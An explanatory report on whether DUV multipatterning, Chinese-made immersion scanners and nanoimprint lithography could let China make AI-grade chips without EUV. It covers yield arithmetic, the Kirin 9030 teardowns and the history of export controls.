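# Could alternatives to EUV lithography weaken chip export controls?

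## What is the EUV chokepoint, and what would count as eroding it?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of advanced processors, including those that train and run AI systems. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines, and export controls keep them out of China. This makes EUV a chokepoint, a stage in the supply chain where a few governments can hold back another country's whole industry. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, quotes the economist Samirul Ariff Othman, who ranks lithography among the most difficult chokepoints in chipmaking.

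The chokepoint lasts only while no other method can do the same job as EUV. Engineers can also make very fine patterns by pressing a stamp into a soft film, drawing with electron beams, using polymers that form stripes on their own, generating short-wavelength light by some other means, or running older machines several times over the same layer. Judging these methods requires knowing roughly how a chip gets its pattern and where the process tends to fail.

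### Building a chip in layers

A chip is a stack of patterned films on a silicon disc called a wafer, which is 300 mm across in advanced factories. The transistors, which act as switches, sit at the bottom, beneath more than a dozen layers of metal wiring.

Each layer goes through much the same cycle. The chipmaker lays down a film of metal or insulator and coats it with resist, a material that changes chemically under light. An exposure tool shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. As ASML's *Lithography principles* explains, the tool then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, until copies cover the wafer. A developing liquid washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil. The chipmaker etches the film through the gaps in the stencil, usually with a reactive gas, then strips off the remaining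 resist and starts on the next layer.

Three quantities describe how well a tool does this. Pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, and half the pitch, called the half-pitch, is roughly the width of a line. Overlay is the error in placing one layer on top of another; if it is too large, a wire misses the contact it should touch. Throughput is the number of wafers the tool can process per hour for one layer. A recent EUV machine, the NXE:3800E, handles over 220 wafers an hour with an overlay of 0.9 nm, according to van Gerven in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*.

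### What "5 nm" refers to

Chipmakers sell their processes under names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm", called nodes, which are labels that no longer match the chip's dimensions. *The Node Is Nonsense* (Moore, 2020) traces how this happened. Until the mid-1990s, the node number matched both the length of a transistor's gate and the half-pitch of the metal wiring, which happened to be about equal. Then gates shrank faster than other features, so "130 nm" transistors had 70 nm gates. By 2011, Intel's "22 nm" process had gates 26 nm long and a half-pitch of 40 nm.

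The industry roadmap that Moore cites gives "5 nm" chips a gate-to-gate distance of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm, so neither dimension is 5 nm. The names still help rank one company's processes by density, but an engineer can learn little from a claim to have made "5 nm" chips without EUV unless it includes the pitches.

### Why the wavelength matters

Whether a given light can print a 36 nm pitch follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

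half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the resist and how the mask is lit. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* puts its physical limit at 0.25. This limit comes from diffraction. A mask of parallel lines splits the light into separate beams, which spread farther apart as the lines get finer. The lens has to collect at least two beams to form an image of the lines. Below 0.25 it collects only one, so the resist is exposed evenly, with no pattern.

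The older method, DUV (deep ultraviolet) immersion lithography, uses 193 nm light. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, above the limit of 1 for a lens in air. The table applies the formula to both methods. The resolutions ASML quotes come from its *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, for an immersion machine, and its *EUV lithography systems*, for EUV.

| | DUV immersion | EUV |
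|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Smallest half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | 35.7 nm | 10.2 nm |
| Finest resolution ASML quotes | 38 nm | 13 nm |
| k1 needed for a 36 nm pitch (18 nm half-pitch) | 0.13 | 0.44 |

As the last row shows, an immersion machine would need a k1 of about half the physical minimum to print the tightest wiring of a "5 nm" chip in one pass. Better resist or lens polishing cannot get k1 below that minimum. An EUV machine can print the same wiring in one pass with k1 comfortably above the minimum. ASML acknowledges that DUV systems have little room left to adjust wavelength or aperture, so bigger lenses would not help immersion machines much either.

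EUV machines have only one supplier because EUV light is hard to work with. Everything absorbs it, even air, so the machine runs in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. A laser makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin every second (Nikkei Asia, *Can China build its own ASML?*).

The limit applies to a single pass. Chipmakers can reach finer pitches with immersion light through multipatterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser rounds of printing, coating and etching. China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC), produces its 7 nm-class chips without EUV. Even factories that own EUV machines still use multipatterning on some layers, and IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) forecasts that chipmakers will keep using both techniques. Under the EUV chokepoint, a sanctioned chipmaker can therefore still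 make small features, but it needs more steps, and each step is another chance to misalign or spoil a layer.

### Why large chips suffer most

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A particle of dust or a break in one line can kill a chip. If such defects fall at random, with an average of D₀ per square centimetre, then a chip of area A catches A × D₀ of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

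Y = exp(−A × D₀)

Because area is in the formula's exponent, defects reduce yield more for large chips such as AI processors. The largest pattern that an immersion machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm, or 8.58 cm², and some AI processors come close to filling it. A phone processor is nearer to 1 cm². For a good process with 0.1 fatal defects per cm², the formula gives a yield of 90% for the small chip and 42% for the full-field one. Suppose a less direct printing method adds twenty steps, each contributing 0.01 fatal defects per cm². Yield then falls to 74% for the small chip and 8% for the large one.

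These defect densities are illustrative, and the formula is pessimistic. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* notes that real defects cluster around particles and wafer edges, so several often land on a chip that is already defective and leave its neighbours intact. Designers can also switch off a faulty block of a large processor and sell the rest, or split one large chip into several small ones and join them in a package. The industry roadmap projects more such splitting because of the trade-off between chip size and yield. These remedies reduce the yield penalty for large chips but don't remove it, and packaging introduces losses of its own.

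### How China lost access to EUV

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could require a licence for many foreign-made goods if US components made up more than 25% of the value, but a Commerce Department audit found that the EUV machine did not meet that threshold. They lobbied the Dutch government instead. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and in July White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch did not renew it. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML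 export licence for China* (2020) reports that the US ambassador later confirmed the pressure on the record.

For three years the restriction rested largely on that one Dutch decision. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, along with help from US citizens and companies. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the controls to the better immersion machines, which it defined by their overlay. For one group of these machines it also cut the 25% threshold to zero, so any US content brings a machine under US law, with one exception. For immersion tools, this closed the gap that had frustrated officials in 2019.

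US allies also restricted exports. In July 2023, Japan, home to Nikon and Canon, the other two makers of lithography machines, began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. A Dutch ban on exporting two advanced immersion models to China took effect on 1 January 2024, and the government had already revoked part of ASML's licence for them, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). In September 2024, the Dutch government replaced Washington as the licensing authority for two older models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

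As far as is publicly known, the EUV restriction has held. In June 2026, after a report that US officials feared an EUV machine had reached China, ASML said it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) also mentions the December 2025 news that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. Agreement among the allies is less secure. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that the government opposes a US bill to force allies to align their controls with Washington's.

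### Three tests for erosion

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts parts for Chinese toolmakers as well as finished tools, arguing that home-grown equipment "would erode the effectiveness" of its other controls. A method erodes the EUV chokepoint to the extent that it lets a country under controls make AI-grade logic without ASML's EUV machines. AI-grade logic here means large processors of the 7 nm class or denser, in numbers that matter for training and running AI. A method has to pass three tests to make such logic without EUV.

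**Printing.** The method must produce the patterns of a real chip layer at the required pitch. Printing parallel lines in a laboratory is only a first step, because a working layer also has line ends, holes and irregular wiring. The whole pattern must align with the layer beneath to within a nanometre or two.

**Yield.** The method must produce large chips that work. Success with small chips is weak evidence of this. By the arithmetic above, a factory with 0.3 defects per cm² could comfortably supply a phone maker but would throw away about twelve of every thirteen full-field processors.

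**Volume.** The method must turn out enough wafers. About 60 full-field chips fit on a wafer, so a million working processors take about 40,000 wafers at a yield of 42%, and about 220,000 at 8%. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* credits the latest immersion machines with more than 6,000 wafers a day. At that rate, one machine can expose a single layer on 40,000 wafers in a week. A tool that exposes one wafer an hour, running day and night, would need more than four and a half years. A state could finish in a year by buying five such tools for each critical layer, or about 25 if the yield were 8%. Because the effects of low yield and low throughput multiply, a method that is mediocre on both can fall far short on volume.

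A Chinese machine that passed all three tests would erode the chokepoint even if it were slow, expensive and impossible to sell abroad. Didier Scemama, an analyst at BofA Global Research, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese lithography is highly unlikely to become competitive with ASML's, but that "it's good enough for China."

A new supplier in an allied country could end ASML's monopoly without eroding the chokepoint. If Canon or Nikon brought out a tool that could replace EUV, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have a second supplier to bargain with, but China would gain nothing as long as the Japanese government refused to license the tool for export there. The controls would depend more heavily on the Japanese government, and regulators would have to make sure that their lists, which they wrote mostly with light-based scanners in mind, covered a machine that worked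 on a different principle. If the tool did reach China, it would be through a gap in those lists or a disagreement between allies.

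## How far can older DUV scanners go without EUV?

China's chipmakers already produce 7 nm-class processors with DUV immersion scanners. An alternative to EUV would weaken the export controls further only if it improved on these scanners, so their limits are the baseline for judging every other method.

A single immersion exposure resolves a half-pitch of about 38 nm, or lines 76 nm apart. Chipmakers use multipatterning for anything finer, and did so well before the controls. TSMC of Taiwan and Intel both made 7 nm chips without EUV, according to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, though production takes longer this way and yields are probably lower.

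### How multipatterning works

The most direct technique, called litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), splits one layer between two masks. The chipmaker prints every other line, etches those lines into a hard film, applies fresh resist and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two exposures at a 76 nm pitch produce a 38 nm pitch, and more masks can split the pattern further.

The difficulty is placing each exposure accurately. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives the overlay of ASML's flagship immersion machines as 2.5 nm. Suppose two exposures are each aligned to the layer below and each land that far off target. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the two sets of lines are misaligned by about 3.5 nm. At a 38 nm pitch, with lines and gaps of 19 nm, one gap shrinks to 15.5 nm and the next widens to 22.5 nm.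 A layer that needs four masks has six pairs of masks that can be misaligned in this way.

Self-aligned patterning avoids much of this error, because the thickness of a coating sets the distance between lines and a second exposure does not. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) turns each printed line into four. SMIC appears to use it for the fins, the upright ridges of silicon that form its transistors. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, inferred from cross-sections of a chip that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart. From there the process would run roughly as follows:

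1. The scanner prints a row of parallel bars, called the core, at a 128 nm pitch. For the final lines to come out evenly spaced, each bar has to be 48 nm wide.
2. A deposition tool coats the bars with an even film 16 nm thick. An etching tool then removes the film from all flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every bar.
3. The chipmaker removes the bars. The spacers stay behind at a 64 nm pitch. Stopping here is self-aligned double patterning.
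4. The spacers, or a copy of them etched into the film below, act as a new core. A second round of coating, etching and removal leaves lines at a 32 nm pitch.
5. The lines now run unbroken across the whole area and join in loops where they wrapped round the ends of the bars. Further masks cut them into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

Starting from a 76 nm pitch, the same steps would reach 19 nm. That is finer than a 3 nm-class chip needs, so line pitch does not limit immersion scanners here. An older analysis on the industry site SemiWiki makes this point and adds that such a chip would need a great many cut masks and restrictive design rules, and that costs would rise.

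SAQP also has placement errors. If the printed bars come out 2 nm too wide, the final gaps repeat as 16, 18, 16 and 14 nm, an unevenness known as pitch walking. The cuts then have to land on these unevenly spaced lines. At a 32 nm pitch, a cut window 32 nm wide covers one line and half the gap on either side. If it lands more than 8 nm off, it either fails to sever the line or cuts into the next one. The scanner's overlay error, any error in the window's size and the pitch walking must together stay within those 8 nm.

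Chipmakers can loosen the alignment requirement for cuts by building alternate lines from different materials, so that the gas that etches one line does not etch its neighbours. The nearest line at risk is then 64 nm away, and the opening for each cut can be wider and still be misaligned by up to 24 nm. Another SemiWiki analysis estimates that, with this method, a layer in SMIC's newest process could need four exposures, one for SAQP and three for cuts. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* also reports up to four exposures per layer.

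*Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a comparison in which a DUV-only 7 nm process needs about 19 multipatterning masks from the transistors up to the second metal layer, while TSMC's N7+, which uses EUV, needs about ten.

### The Kirin 9030 teardowns

The best public evidence of how far SMIC has taken these techniques is the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor from late 2025. Two competing firms have taken it apart. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the manufacturing process as N+3, a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner of the research firm SemiAnalysis published detailed measurements and compared the chip with one made on TSMC's N6, a late 7 nm-class process that uses some EUV.

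In the table, M0 is the lowest layer of metal wiring, and M1 to M3 are the layers above it. The last column is derived from the single-exposure limit of 76 nm.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Minimum patterning for N+3 with immersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | quadruple |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | double |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | quadruple |
| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm | double |
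| M2 pitch | 40 nm | about 40 nm | double |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | about 40 nm | double |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm | |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million | |

These figures come from a small number of cuts through the chip, so differences of a nanometre or two mean little. But the case for SAQP at M0 rests on wire width as well as pitch. The widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which is the kind of unevenness SAQP produces. M1 and M2 are almost exactly at the 38 nm limit of double patterning, so SMIC has little room to shrink those layers further without SAQP.

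SMIC also saved space through layout. It gives each transistor only two fins, as N6's dense version does, and separates neighbouring cells by the width of one dummy gate, where older designs used two. It also places the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do. These changes make the chip denser without finer printing, but they leave the designer and the factory less margin, for example because fewer fins carry less current.

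### Why a tight metal pitch does not make a 5 nm process

SMIC's N+3 process has a metal pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's current processors on 18A, Intel's most advanced process. SMIC's wiring is finer by this measure, but the comparison is misleading.

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small blocks of a fixed height arranged in rows. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, so its area is proportional to gate pitch multiplied by cell height. N6 and N+3 both have a gate pitch of 57 nm, but cell height is 240 nm in N6 and 228 nm in N+3, which makes N+3's cells 5% smaller. This is consistent with N+3's measured density, which is 5% higher than N6's.

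A finer metal pitch increases density only by allowing shorter cells, and SMIC used most of the gain to fit an extra wire in each cell instead, which eases the connections inside it. N+3 has five M0 wires between the power rails of each cell, where N6 and SMIC's previous process, N+2, have four. Five wires at a 32.5 nm pitch take up about 163 nm, nearly the same as four at 40 nm, which take up 160 nm.

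Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer in 18A, which freed space on the front and let it keep wider spacing between the M0 wires. By Ahmad and Wagner's measure, N+3 is still 38% less dense than 18A's high-density cells. N+3 would need about a fifth more transistors per square millimetre to match TSMC's N5, which entered production in 2020.

The two firms agree on that point. TechInsights found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and its later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* repeats the finding. The firms seem to differ on where the improvement over N+2 came from. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights saw little change in the fin pitch, the gate pitch or the shape of the transistors, but Ahmad and Wagner measured a 9.5% cut in gate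 pitch, from 63 to 57 nm. The firms may partly disagree about what counts as little change. TechInsights sells its full measurements to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily resolve the disagreement.

A teardown shows what SMIC can print, but not how many chips it discards. SemiAnalysis has estimated the defect density of SMIC's 7 nm production at about 0.14 per cm², roughly twice that of TSMC's N5 and N6. The Kirin 9030 covers only about 140 mm², a sixth of the largest field a scanner can expose, so its use in phones is weak evidence of how well SMIC can make large AI processors.

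### Published routes to denser chips

Ahmad and Wagner sketch two further generations that SMIC could attempt with immersion scanners. The first, N+4, would return to four M0 wires per cell, cutting cell height to 198 nm, and would tighten the gate pitch to 54 nm. The same area calculation gives 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the density of N5. But M2 would have to shrink to about 35 nm, and M1 probably to 36 nm. Both would need SAQP, which SMIC seems to use only for the fins and M0. Each change looks feasible by itself, but making them all at once would be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, with less room for error. The second, N+5, could reach about 164 million transistors per mm² by moving power wiring and some contacts to the back of the wafer. SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides.

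SMIC's patents describe even finer pitches. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, Frederick Chen, who analyses lithography patents under the name chentfred, describes one that SMIC filed in China in October 2024. It divides a metal layer into zones. SAQP produces wires at a 24 nm pitch in the dense zones, and LELE produces wires at a pitch of 38 nm or more elsewhere, where the designer can choose their widths and spacing more freely. The whole layer takes five masks, as many as Chen would expect for the dense zones alone, because three of the masks are used in both kinds of zone. He estimates that cells in the dense zones could be 156 nm tall, similar to those in TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes, but he expects a lower overall density because the looser wiring takes up space.

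SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, has a patent for a sparser patterning scheme. Chen's *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique* finds that the scheme could make a metal layer at a 28 nm pitch with three DUV masks, as long as designers never place two breaks in the lines too close together.

These analyses show that immersion lithography can form the patterns. They are weaker evidence of what a factory could produce, because companies patent ideas partly for their novelty. Chen describes a simpler sequence that would achieve the same result as SMIC's but says it would be too mundane for a patent application.

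Engineers in China have themselves raised concerns about variation. In 2023 a Shanghai-based group published a plan for 5 nm-class logic without EUV, with a metal pitch of about 30 nm and a gate pitch of about 50 nm. Some layers would need six masks. Chen, in *CSTIC 2023*, estimates about 80 masks for the multipatterned layers alone, and reports that the group worried most about controlling line width and overlay. An error too small to matter in one exposure can become serious when dozens of other exposures have to align with it.

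Huawei also plans to stack layers of transistors on top of each other. In its roadmap, it promises 295 million transistors per mm² by 2031, counting every layer above the same area of the package. Using the same method, Ahmad and Wagner calculated 460 million per mm² for 2026 for AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks TSMC silicon. Stacking may well improve Chinese chips, but manufacturers still need a scanner to pattern each layer.

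### China's own immersion scanners

Until recently, all of those scanners were foreign. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines. A Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then cited one anonymous source in naming the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The story describes a state-owned firm founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. The company has absorbed teams from two earlier scanner makers, Yuliangsheng (a SiCarrier affiliate) and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE).

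The plan is for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML ships about 130 immersion systems a year. Accounts differ on the delivery date of the first five. The July reports put deliveries later in the year, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna was already delivering them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026), qualifying the machines could take many months, and some critical parts still come from Japan.

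Aishengna has not published throughput or overlay figures, and overlay may matter more than resolution here. SMIC began trials of a Yuliangsheng scanner in 2025, and van Gerven (2025) relays the claim in *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* that it supports 28 nm chips and could stretch to 7 nm through multipatterning. That is optically believable, since SMIC does the same with ASML's machines. But the Financial Times likened the Yuliangsheng scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008, and ASML took until 2015 to ship the NXT:1980Di, which could place patterns accurately enough for 7 nm work. A scanner can print good 28 nm chips and still be too imprecise for a layer that takes four exposures. JP Morgan analysts made a similar but broader point, writing that what counts is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

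In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), the AI Futures Project expects Chinese scanners capable of 7 nm production to enter large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038. In one estimate, it equates the 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 technology and adds the eight to eleven years that ASML and TSMC then took to reach 7 nm, which gives 2033 to 2036. The bank UBS expects faster progress, with high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

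Both could be right, because a factory can produce many scanners that are good enough for 28 nm before it produces any that are good enough for 7 nm. The AI Futures estimate also relies on one company's history, and Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing which designs worked. The July report came out after the forecast and is a reason to move it earlier, but only somewhat, because five untested machines are limited evidence.

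In November 2026 SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its own front-end scanners were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The claim does not necessarily cover immersion scanners, because the most advanced scanner SMEE is known to ship is a dry machine for 90 nm-class chips.

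### Dependence on ASML's installed machines

China still makes all its advanced chips, including the Kirin 9030, on ASML scanners. It imported about 180 DUV machines of all types between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. Some Chinese factories can still buy the NXT:1980Di under Dutch licence. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong at the government's direction. That spreads the know-how beyond one company, but Hua Hong needs suitable scanners to use it.

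Multipatterning makes chipmakers more dependent on regular maintenance and spare parts for their scanners. A layer that takes four exposures uses four times the scanner hours of a single-exposure layer and tolerates less drift in the machine's alignment. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls. Chinese factories have turned to third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older machines running and to upgrade them.

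A US bill, the MATCH Act, would go further and ban servicing of immersion scanners already installed at SMIC, Hua Hong and other named firms. It had passed a House committee by July 2026 but not the full House. If the Netherlands and Japan also enforced a servicing ban, it would threaten China's existing output, whereas the EUV ban only limits what China can build next. It would also give Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to accept Aishengna's machines, even slow and imprecise ones. They could use the domestic scanners for less demanding layers and save the ASML machines for the layers with the tightest overlay requirements.

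## Can nanoimprint lithography print leading-edge logic?

SMIC may need four exposures to make one layer of its tightest wiring, but nanoimprint lithography could make that layer in one step. The chipmaker presses a patterned quartz stamp, the template, into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. No lens forms an image, so diffraction does not limit the pitch. The method can print lines roughly as fine as a template maker can etch into quartz.

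Canon of Japan sells the most advanced nanoimprint tool, the FPA-1200NZ2C, released in October 2023. The memory makers Kioxia and Micron have been evaluating it, and Canon (2024) announced that it had shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a chip consortium, for research and prototypes. Prinano, a less mature Chinese rival, delivered a machine to a photonic-chip maker in June 2026, but 虎嗅网's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026) still describes the use of nanoimprint for advanced logic as exploratory.

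### How the machine prints a field

Canon's tool patterns one field of 26 by 33 mm at a time, the same size as a scanner's largest exposure. It repeats this about 100 times to cover a wafer, including partial fields at the edge. Sreenivasan (2017), in *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits*, sets out the process, and Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, describe the current machine. Each field goes through these steps:

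1. An inkjet head lays down 10,000 to 100,000 drops of thin liquid resist, each a few trillionths of a litre. Software plans the drops in advance and puts more resist where the template has more recesses to fill.
2. Gas pressure behind the template makes its centre bulge by 10 to 15 micrometres, so that the middle touches the drops first.
3. The tool lowers the template and lets it flatten. The resist spreads outwards from the centre, which leaves fewer trapped bubbles.
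4. Capillary action draws the resist into the recesses. A thin film remains beneath the pattern, and the chipmaker later has to etch through it. For features 50 nm tall, the film should be 13 to 25 nm thick and even to about 3 nm.
5. While the resist is still liquid, microscopes read alignment marks through the transparent template. The tool shifts the template, squeezes its edges with 16 small actuators and corrects finer distortions by warming selected spots with a laser.
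6. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist.
7. The tool lifts the template away in about a tenth of a second. A release coating makes the resist cling about 25 times less strongly to the template than to the wafer.

Filling and alignment take the most time, about 1.1 seconds according to Sreenivasan. Koch and Patel give 1.3 seconds for the whole imprint, plus about 10% for handling and measurement. A wafer with a hundred fields then takes 143 seconds, which agrees with their figure of 25 wafers an hour for one cell, the unit that processes a single wafer. Canon groups four cells into a system that handles 100 wafers an hour, a little under half the rate of a recent EUV machine.

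Speeding up the cycle tends to create defects. Fujifilm researchers explain in *Novel Patterning Technologies*, the 2025 conference programme of the optics society SPIE, that some recesses stay empty if the resist has less time to spread. Additives that help the template come away cleanly also slow the spreading. Canon is testing a solvent-diluted resist that spreads faster and loses the solvent before the template comes down.

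### Making templates at the size of the chip

Templates wear out, so chipmakers print with copies and keep the original. Koch and Patel describe three generations of templates. A mask writer, which draws with many electron beams at once, makes the master template; writing a modern mask pattern takes it at least eight hours. An imprint tool then copies the master into quartz to make submasters, and copies those to make the working templates that touch wafers. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026) gives Canon's target for the copying tool as four templates an hour. When Canon compared three copies of one master, the positions of their features differed by only about 0.4 nm.

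A master template is harder to make than a photomask. A scanner's optics shrink the mask pattern fourfold, so a feature that is 4 nm out of place on the mask is only 1 nm out of place on the wafer. A template prints at full size, so the same error stays 4 nm. Its features also have to be as small as those on the chip. Koch and Patel estimate that the finest features on today's photomasks are about 40 nm across, while a template for a critical logic layer would need features closer to 20 nm.

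The scanner's advantage has shrunk. Sreenivasan notes that optical masks now carry so many fine corrections for diffraction that their smallest features are far less than four times the size of the printed ones. A template also has only a sixteenth of a photomask's patterned area, so it takes less time to write.

Small features also make templates hard to inspect and repair. Resnick, who works for Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary, acknowledges that electron-beam inspection can resolve the features but is too slow, and that optical inspection is fast enough but lacks the resolution. He also says repair at small pitches is largely untested. These problems affect how many templates a factory could afford to use.

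### What nanoimprint offers

Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* gives a minimum line width of 14 nm and forecasts 10 nm with better templates. If the lines and gaps are equally wide, 14 nm lines have a pitch of 28 nm, tighter than the 32.5 nm pitch of SMIC's finest wiring. In December 2025, Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which makes templates for Canon's tool, announced a template with 10 nm lines. DNP presents it as suitable for 1.4 nm-generation logic, according to the press release in Vruno's *Nanoimprint Lithography from Dai Nippon to Replace Extreme UV for Semiconductors* (2025).

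DNP made those lines by self-aligned double patterning on the template, according to IBS Electronics' *DNP’s 10nm Nanoimprint Template Signals a New Path Beyond EUV* (2025). A factory could then do its multipatterning once, on the master template, instead of on every wafer. But DNP has shown a pattern of lines, and logic also needs cuts and irregular connections.

Users report coarser results than Canon and DNP do. SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own* reports that Tomohiro Iwaki of Micron said at SPIE's 2024 conference that nanoimprint could reach a 40 nm pitch, between DUV and EUV. Koch and Patel add that customers expect to need double patterning below 20 nm because the master's lines are too rough. SMIC already makes wiring at a 40 nm pitch with double patterning, so at that pitch nanoimprint would save steps without making the chip denser. Developers are still pursuing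 finer patterns. SPIE's *Novel Patterning Technologies 2026* lists a paper on process integration toward a half-pitch of "1X nm", industry shorthand for 10 to 19 nm.

Nanoimprint also avoids EUV's photon noise. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so a given dose contains far fewer photons, and a small spot of resist may by chance receive too few. That leaves rough edges and sometimes a missing hole. With nanoimprint, similar random errors arise mainly when the mask writer makes the master. The mask writer only has to write the pattern once, so it can use a slow resist that needs a heavy dose, which averages out much of the randomness.

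One imprint can form two levels of a pattern because the template's recesses can have different depths. Canon and Tokyo Electron are developing this for dual damascene, the standard way of making a wire together with the vertical connection beneath it. Light-based methods usually need a separate mask for each.

Koch and Patel think a four-cell nanoimprint system probably costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner, or roughly a quarter as much per wafer after allowing for its lower speed. Both figures exclude the cost of templates. If Canon's claim of a 90% power saving is right, the system would draw about 100 kW, compared with more than 1 MW for an EUV scanner.

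### How long a template lasts

Koch and Patel report that customers trying the tool get about 50 wafers from a template, while Canon claims more than ten times that. Resnick has since given a template life of 80 lots, which is 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot, or 40 times the customers' figure. A photomask, which doesn't touch the wafer, lasts well over 100,000 wafers.

The table shows how many working templates a factory would use up if it processed 20,000 wafers a month and imprinted ten layers on each, making 200,000 wafer passes a month. The copying times assume Canon's target of four copies an hour. Koch and Patel say that inspecting a template takes about as long as using it up, so the inspection times assume two hours per template, the time it takes to imprint 50 wafers at 25 an hour.

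| Template life | Templates per month | Hours of copying | Hours to inspect every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wafers (customers' accounts) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 500 wafers (ten times the customers' figure) | 400 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 wafers (Resnick) | 100 | 25 | 200 |

With photomasks, the same factory would need ten, one per layer, and each would last at least five months.

Two copying machines could keep up even in the worst case, but inspection would be unmanageable. The 8,000 hours of inspection needed each month would occupy 11 machines, one for each imprint cell, even if each ran without a break for all of the month's roughly 720 hours. Koch and Patel estimate that equipping a single modern factory this way would take about as many mask inspection tools as the world makes in a year. If each mask lasted for 500 wafers, the factory would need two inspection machines, which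 is much more realistic, provided that they could resolve the features at all.

The factory could instead inspect the master thoroughly and only a sample of the copies. Some flawed templates would then reach production, and each would print its flaw in the same place in every field. Engineers can catch such flaws on the printed wafers because they repeat. If each wafer holds about 60 full-field processors, a bad template that lasted 50 wafers could spoil at most 3,000 processors. One that lasted 2,000 wafers could spoil 120,000 if nobody noticed, so a factory with durable templates would still have to check its wafers regularly.

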